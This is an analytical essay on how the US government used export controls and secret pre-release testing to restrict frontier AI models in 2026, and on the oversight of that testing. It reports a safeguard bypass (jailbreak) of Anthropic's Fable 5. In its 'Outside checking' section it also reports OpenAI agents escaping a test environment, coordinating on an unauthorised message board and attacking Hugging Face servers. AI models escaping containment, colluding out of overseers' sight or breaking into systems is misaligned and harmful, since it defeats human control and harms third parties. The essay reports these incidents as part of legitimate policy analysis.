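On the public evidence, the bypass was a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown, but officials may have known more. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

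### How export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. To apply it to Anthropic's models, the department had to take four steps:

1. Treat an AI model as a controlled technology.
2. Impose the license requirement on one company by private letter.
3. Find an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model.
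4. Treat answering a foreigner's prompt as an export.

The second and most familiar step is an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

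Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But the act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and he did not identify one.

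The third step rests on a regulation about military intelligence services in a short list of countries. Lutnick used it to cover every foreign national, so Anthropic needed a license to serve even a Canadian in Toronto because of what Russian intelligence might do with the model. Mayer Brown calls this reach unprecedented. A narrower finding, that China's services wanted a model this good at hacking, would be easy to defend.

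The fourth step looks weakest. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Claude's users see only its replies, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

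The government could answer that a model's replies can leak the technology, because rivals can train their own models on them. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules on ordinary software do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

Legal opinion was divided. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the framework "facially plausible" and suggested that some of a model's outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as technology. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems stronger when applied to ordinary customers. The government would have a better case for stopping Anthropic from sharing the weights with its foreign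 employees, but an order limited to that would have left Fable 5 on the market.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule. An order of doubtful legality can still work, because a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually comply before challenging it.

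### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any licensing requirement, ten days before the directive.

| | Executive Order 14409 | June 12 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Before release to trusted partners | Three days after public release |
| Force | Developer may decline | License required, with civil and criminal penalties |
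| Standard | Classified threshold of cyber capability, not yet set in June | "Unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use |
| Duration | Up to 30 days | Until the commerce secretary lifts it |

The two do not formally conflict, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, connected them in July. He told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, according to S&P Global (2026). This is the most direct public evidence that a company may face consequences for skipping the voluntary review.

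### What makes a review hard to refuse

Export rules are the government's strongest tool because they can stop sales within hours. They also let officials reverse their decisions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

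Those commitments included working with the government on standards for current and future releases. Anthropic also promised officials wider early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and significant computing power. In this case, control over release led to more early access.

Procurement gives the government leverage over companies that sell to it or its contractors. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic over its contract terms, so in June the government had less of this leverage over Anthropic than it would have had over OpenAI or Google.

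Liability could make the review hard to refuse even if officials did nothing. Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become standards of care, which courts use to judge whether a company was negligent. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could argue that a careful developer would have let the government test it first. Customers may add to the pressure, as Spencer Fane advises them to require AI suppliers to declare that their models face no pending or threatened export action.

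Publicly blaming a developer requires no legal authority. Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" while the company, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a charge is hard for a developer to answer because publishing the full details of a bypass could help attackers.

### Releases after June 2026

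OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is better evidence of voluntary access turning into control than Anthropic's models. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

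OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations after sending officials the names of the customers it proposed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI had rated the model below its own "critical" threshold for cyber capability. The US center tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stood by in Washington to answer questions. The administration then lifted the restrictions, and general release followed on July 9.

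The limits lasted 13 days and required no directive. OpenAI said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm, but its main rival had just lost two models overnight. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, since OpenAI had planned two more weeks of its own testing.

The government's role in later releases is harder to establish. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because of its own test results, and the government asked for no changes. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, but it is unclear whether officials insisted on this. Models of this class have reached the market, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the successor to the model that Lutnick stopped, is on general sale.

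No American frontier developer is known to have refused a government review since June. The closest case is Anthropic's reported decision to keep Fable online on June 12, which lasted less than a day. The lack of known refusals could mean that companies value the tests or that they are afraid to refuse.

### Did early access cause the intervention?

The known sequence of events suggests that early access did not cause the June directive. The government's tests before release led to no known objection, and Amazon raised the alarm from its work on a product that was already public. Amazon could have made the same report even if no official had seen Fable before its release.

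Kessler, however, told the committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", and he named the US center as the body that does such assessments. He did not say when the evaluation took place or what it found. If the center thought the original safeguards were strong, its tests were probably not the main reason for the ban.

Other information that Anthropic shared may have mattered more. The government knew about the extra Mythos partners because Anthropic told it, and the Washington Post reported that this damaged trust before Fable existed as a product. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the government.

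Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible cause of the directive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of similar ability. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the case for hostility, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. However, OpenAI received a polite request, while Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline.

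Early access made it easier for officials to control the release of GPT-5.6. They could ask for a limited launch because they knew about the model beforehand. Without that notice, they could only have recalled it after release, which is more disruptive and needs legal authority.

### Would clear rules have prevented it?

Much of the argument on June 12 was about how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed standard for judging it. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first. If both sides had agreed beforehand that a low score gave the developer a week to fix the problem, Fable 5 might have stayed online.

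Anthropic had already been through a review before release, but such a review cannot settle what to do about a fault discovered afterwards. Preventing the shutdown would have required rules for recalls, with a deadline for repairs and someone to settle disputes. Even those rules might not have helped if officials mainly wanted time to protect their own networks, because repairing Fable would not have given them that time. Clear rules would probably have changed how the government intervened more than whether it intervened.

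Events since the August framework partly support the case for rules. GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6, yet it was released without any known government restriction. But officials also had two more months to prepare, so the framework may not be the reason. Informal control also continued, as the White House asked companies in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them.

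On June 18, four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the directive, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Answers to several of them would help to decide between these explanations, as would some other records:

- **The first draft of the controls.** If officials wrote it before June 9, Amazon's report was the occasion for the directive and not its cause.
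- **The government's test reports on Fable 5.** If testers had already found the same weakness and thought it minor, the later alarm is hard to explain on technical grounds.
- **Tests of rival models.** If officials never tried the technique on GPT-5.5, they had no basis for treating Fable as a special danger.

None of these records would establish whether a company is free to decline the review. That would become clear only from how the government responded to a developer that declined and then released a model as capable as Mythos.

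## Can secret testing serve as public oversight?

Government testing can serve as public oversight, even in secret, if the tester is independent enough to report bad news, someone else can check the record, and an institution has the power to act on the results. American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, but they can order a bank to change its practices, and an inspector general publishes a review after an especially costly failure. The American AI tests of 2026 are also confidential but mostly lack these protections.

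### A record that others can check

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US center to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction. At the time, concern was growing that people could misuse models such as Claude Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not explain the halt publicly, and its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part, since some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

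The center still publishes some of its work. Since June, according to NIST's list of the center's publications, it has released reports on three Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The Associated Press's November report, carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. NIST is accepting public comments on the draft guide until February 22, 2027, according to *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

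The list includes no report devoted to an American model since the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it was apparently keeping most of its work on American models private well before the halt.

Its reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Trump's AI Action Plan had asked the center to check these models for Communist Party talking points and to publish the results where appropriate. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about reports that the center no longer published such findings. Fear of hackers cannot explain this omission, because knowing that a chatbot repeats propaganda does not help anyone break into a network. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt by September 1, and also asked why the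 department had removed web pages about its testing agreements.

The August 2026 testing framework is also secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group accepted that the benchmark and threshold could stay classified, but it wanted the framework's text, the terms for companies, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the program.

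On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but still declined to produce key documents. The framework therefore remained unpublished in November, three months after officials finished it.

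Officials cited three exemptions to justify withholding the framework: classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal documents such as drafts and legal advice. The first fits poorly with a White House official's remark in August that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The third fits poorly because the text was finished and officials had gone over it with OpenAI, Google and other companies. A judge may reject some of these claims, but the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold the document.

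### An independent tester

The US center was never fully independent, because it belongs to a department that promotes American technology abroad. It also lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another, but the AP reports a resignation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also been the center's acting director.

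The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the AP. Transformer puts the center's funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that measure, the British institute has almost six times as much.

The difference in resources may help explain why OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the US center. But the US center may also have found weaknesses that the companies did not publish, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

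Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. It is unclear whether they have moved, or whether the same plan included the request for informal reporting to a White House office that two former officials described to the AP.

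The official reason for the move, poor coordination with the Commerce Department, makes some sense. The center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to stop Anthropic's models in June. A tester who is present when the president's advisers argue about a jailbreak can correct a mistake before they act on it. Supporters of closer ties also told the AP that the center might gain prominence and perhaps more money.

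Frazier (2026) makes a similar point about Cairncross's own office in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*. Citing earlier work by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, he explains that an office with few legal powers depends on being close to the president and having his confidence.

But Cairncross's office also shows the limits of being close to the president. Although the office is in the White House, Cairncross had no advance notice in May when Trump postponed signing the executive order on AI, and Trump's budget would cut the office's funding by $3 million. An adviser can also lose the president's confidence by bringing him unwelcome findings.

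Critics told the AP that the center's findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the reports remain secret. The center's officials would also answer to Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the halt to publication. In October, he warned against overregulating AI and called for deeper cooperation with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). Moving closer to the White House would probably make the testers more influential as advisers but less suitable as overseers.

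### A body able to act

The center cannot stop a model's release, and the NSA's finding that a model is covered carries no penalty. The Commerce Department's export control bureau did stop two models in June, on disputed legal grounds, but no law requires it to base such decisions on test results.

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration who makes these decisions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In a letter containing nine questions, they also asked which legal powers officials would use, whether a company could submit technical evidence and appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. One signatory, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. If even he lacked clear answers, classified oversight by Congress was probably not working well either.

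Some Republicans also want more oversight. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research where possible. In August, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about federal oversight of unreleased models, after several had broken into other organisations' systems (Office of Senator Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026)).

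### The case for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that published results can help attackers. Criminals who read that one model is unusually good at breaking into networks learn which model to jailbreak or steal. If the report also describes how testers got past the model's safeguards, they can start with those methods. Even with only a bare statement that a model can carry out a certain attack, they can avoid trying models that can't. This information is most dangerous before release, when hospitals and power companies have not yet had a chance to repair their software.

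The center's choice of what to publish seems at first to conflict with this argument. In July, it and the British institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Khanna's letter, they found that this Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 cannot be recalled because anyone can download it, whereas an American company can usually fix a weakness in a model that runs on its own servers.

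But attackers can easily test an open model themselves, so the report probably told them little. A report on an unreleased American model might give them their first information about it. That risk justifies secrecy until the model has launched and the developer has fixed any serious faults, but it doesn't justify withholding every result a year later, when customers have long been using the model.

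Secrecy also keeps test questions valid. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a benchmark and has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It will get that fifth right and half of the rest, scoring 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% instead of 50%, so testers would overestimate its ability. Questions about nuclear or biological risks may also be dangerous to publish.

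This is a good reason to hide the questions, but not the scores. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July NIST announced a platform that grades models on data that only it provides. Some openness is possible even for dangerous subjects. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale AI, through its partnership with the center, published a benchmark for assessing chemical risks.

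The strongest argument for secrecy may be that companies share more in confidence. A developer preparing to sell shares to the public has good reason to withhold a version of its model with fewer safeguards if it expects the worst transcripts to be published. According to Axios, the framework is supposed to set terms for confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and developers would probably not hand over their most sensitive material without them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. While access remains voluntary, requiring officials to publish everything would probably lead to fewer and shallower tests.

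Companies tolerate some publication of findings. The British institute has published embarrassing findings about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company is known to have cut off access in response. OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to publish the center's findings when a model does badly. Trade secrets and unfixed faults need to be kept confidential, but the case for withholding overall results is weaker.

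### What the public loses

#### Outside checking

The two joint reports from 2024 were public, so readers could compare them and see that the measurements were rough. Nobody outside the government and the companies can compare the center's unpublished tests this way, or check Anthropic's claim that the center's researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards.

Private organisations have been more open about a serious failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident, and the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts. METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

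Protect Democracy notes that researchers working to prevent another such failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. They might duplicate the government's tests or wrongly assume that officials have covered the problem.

#### Comparison between models

A government tester can run the same tests on rival companies' models, a comparison the companies themselves have little incentive to make fairly. For example, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber capabilities, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These comparisons help customers choose a model and help everyone judge the size of the American lead.

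The center has published no similar comparison of new American models. In June, Anthropic claimed that rival models could match the results of the Fable 5 jailbreak, and a published test could have settled whether that was true. If officials treated two similar models differently, outsiders would find it hard to prove without published results.

#### Notice to users and allies

Customers had no useful warning before Anthropic's models went offline in June. The five senators argue that such uncertainty will lead businesses and allied governments to avoid American models for important work, and that they may adopt Chinese ones instead. The senators note that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. That is weak evidence, since shares rise for many reasons, but customers have a clear reason to want a backup.

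To plan their own tests, allies also need to know how the review works. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn the details.

Britain partly makes up for these losses. Its institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of testing it, so American users could learn about an American model from a foreign government. But this depends on early access that the White House interrupted in September 2026 and could presumably interrupt again.

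### What could be done

Several proposals would make testing more accountable without revealing dangerous details. Most would repair only part of the damage.

| Remedy | Outside checking | Comparison between models | Notice to users and allies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment by federally funded research centers | Yes, but only by cleared experts | In private | No |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | Only of how officials choose partners | No | Some |
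| Unclassified summaries | Some | Yes, if tests are consistent | Yes |
| Reports to cleared committees | Yes, but only by legislators and their staff | In private | No |
| A statute for the center | Only if it requires publication | Only if it requires publication | Only if it requires publication |

#### Federally funded research centers

Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, the Defense Department would appoint these centers to assess the NSA's cyber standards. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Cleared officials would still make the final decision about each model.

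These experts could catch a faulty test or a badly chosen threshold. They would be independent of AI companies, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and provide much of their funding, so they would be better placed to correct a technical mistake than to challenge the NSA over a decision it wanted to defend. Sending their assessments directly to Congress as well would reduce this problem.

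#### Published criteria for trusted partners

NIST would consult the NSA and CISA before publishing the federation's proposed criteria. A water company that failed to get early access to a model could then see whether officials had applied the criteria fairly, and allies could find out whether they were eligible.

Disclosing that water companies can qualify would create little security risk, because attackers would gain little from knowing it. Publishing the partners' names would be riskier, since thieves would learn who has the newest model. Officials could give those names to Congress in confidence. The public would not learn from any of this how dangerous a model is or whether the test was any good.

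#### Unclassified summaries

Publishing a short summary of the tests after each model's release would restore the most public oversight with the least downside. The summary could state which version was tested, what access the testers had, how the main scores compared with those of earlier models, and whether the developer had fixed the serious faults. Testers could leave out their questions, working attacks and any unfixed weaknesses.

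Congress already uses a similar format. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report on Chinese AI models with public findings and recommendations and a classified annex.

Whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out. An administration could publish favourable results for one company and withhold another's by calling them classified. A fixed format and a deadline would make this harder, but someone with access to the full record would still need to check that the summary was accurate.

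#### Reports to cleared committees of Congress

Members of the intelligence and armed services committees could do that checking. They can study secret results, question the NSA's director and withhold funding. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, which would let the public see the general policy while legislators examined the sensitive parts.

Committees cannot replace public scrutiny, because members may not repeat the secrets they learn, and few of their staff are likely to be experts in AI testing. They can also be slow. The Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's interrogation program in 2009 and did not publish its summary until December 2014. AI models can become outdated within months, so quarterly reports, with immediate notice of any attempt to stop a release, would work better than occasional investigations.

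#### A statute for the center

The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. The narrower of the two House proposals, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the US center's role into law and call for a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The other, the draft Great American AI Act, would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Under that draft, the center would also license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations.

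A statute would mainly make the center more independent and stable. It could give the director a fixed term, although the law limits how far Congress can protect officials from being fired by a president. Reliable funding would make it easier to recruit staff and run more thorough tests.

A permanent center could still keep all its results secret. To restore the public record, Congress would have to require a public summary of the results by a deadline, perhaps 60 days after each model's release, and a written explanation to the relevant committees whenever officials withheld one. If Congress also wanted the tests to influence releases, it would have to require the Commerce Department to consider the center's findings before restricting a model.
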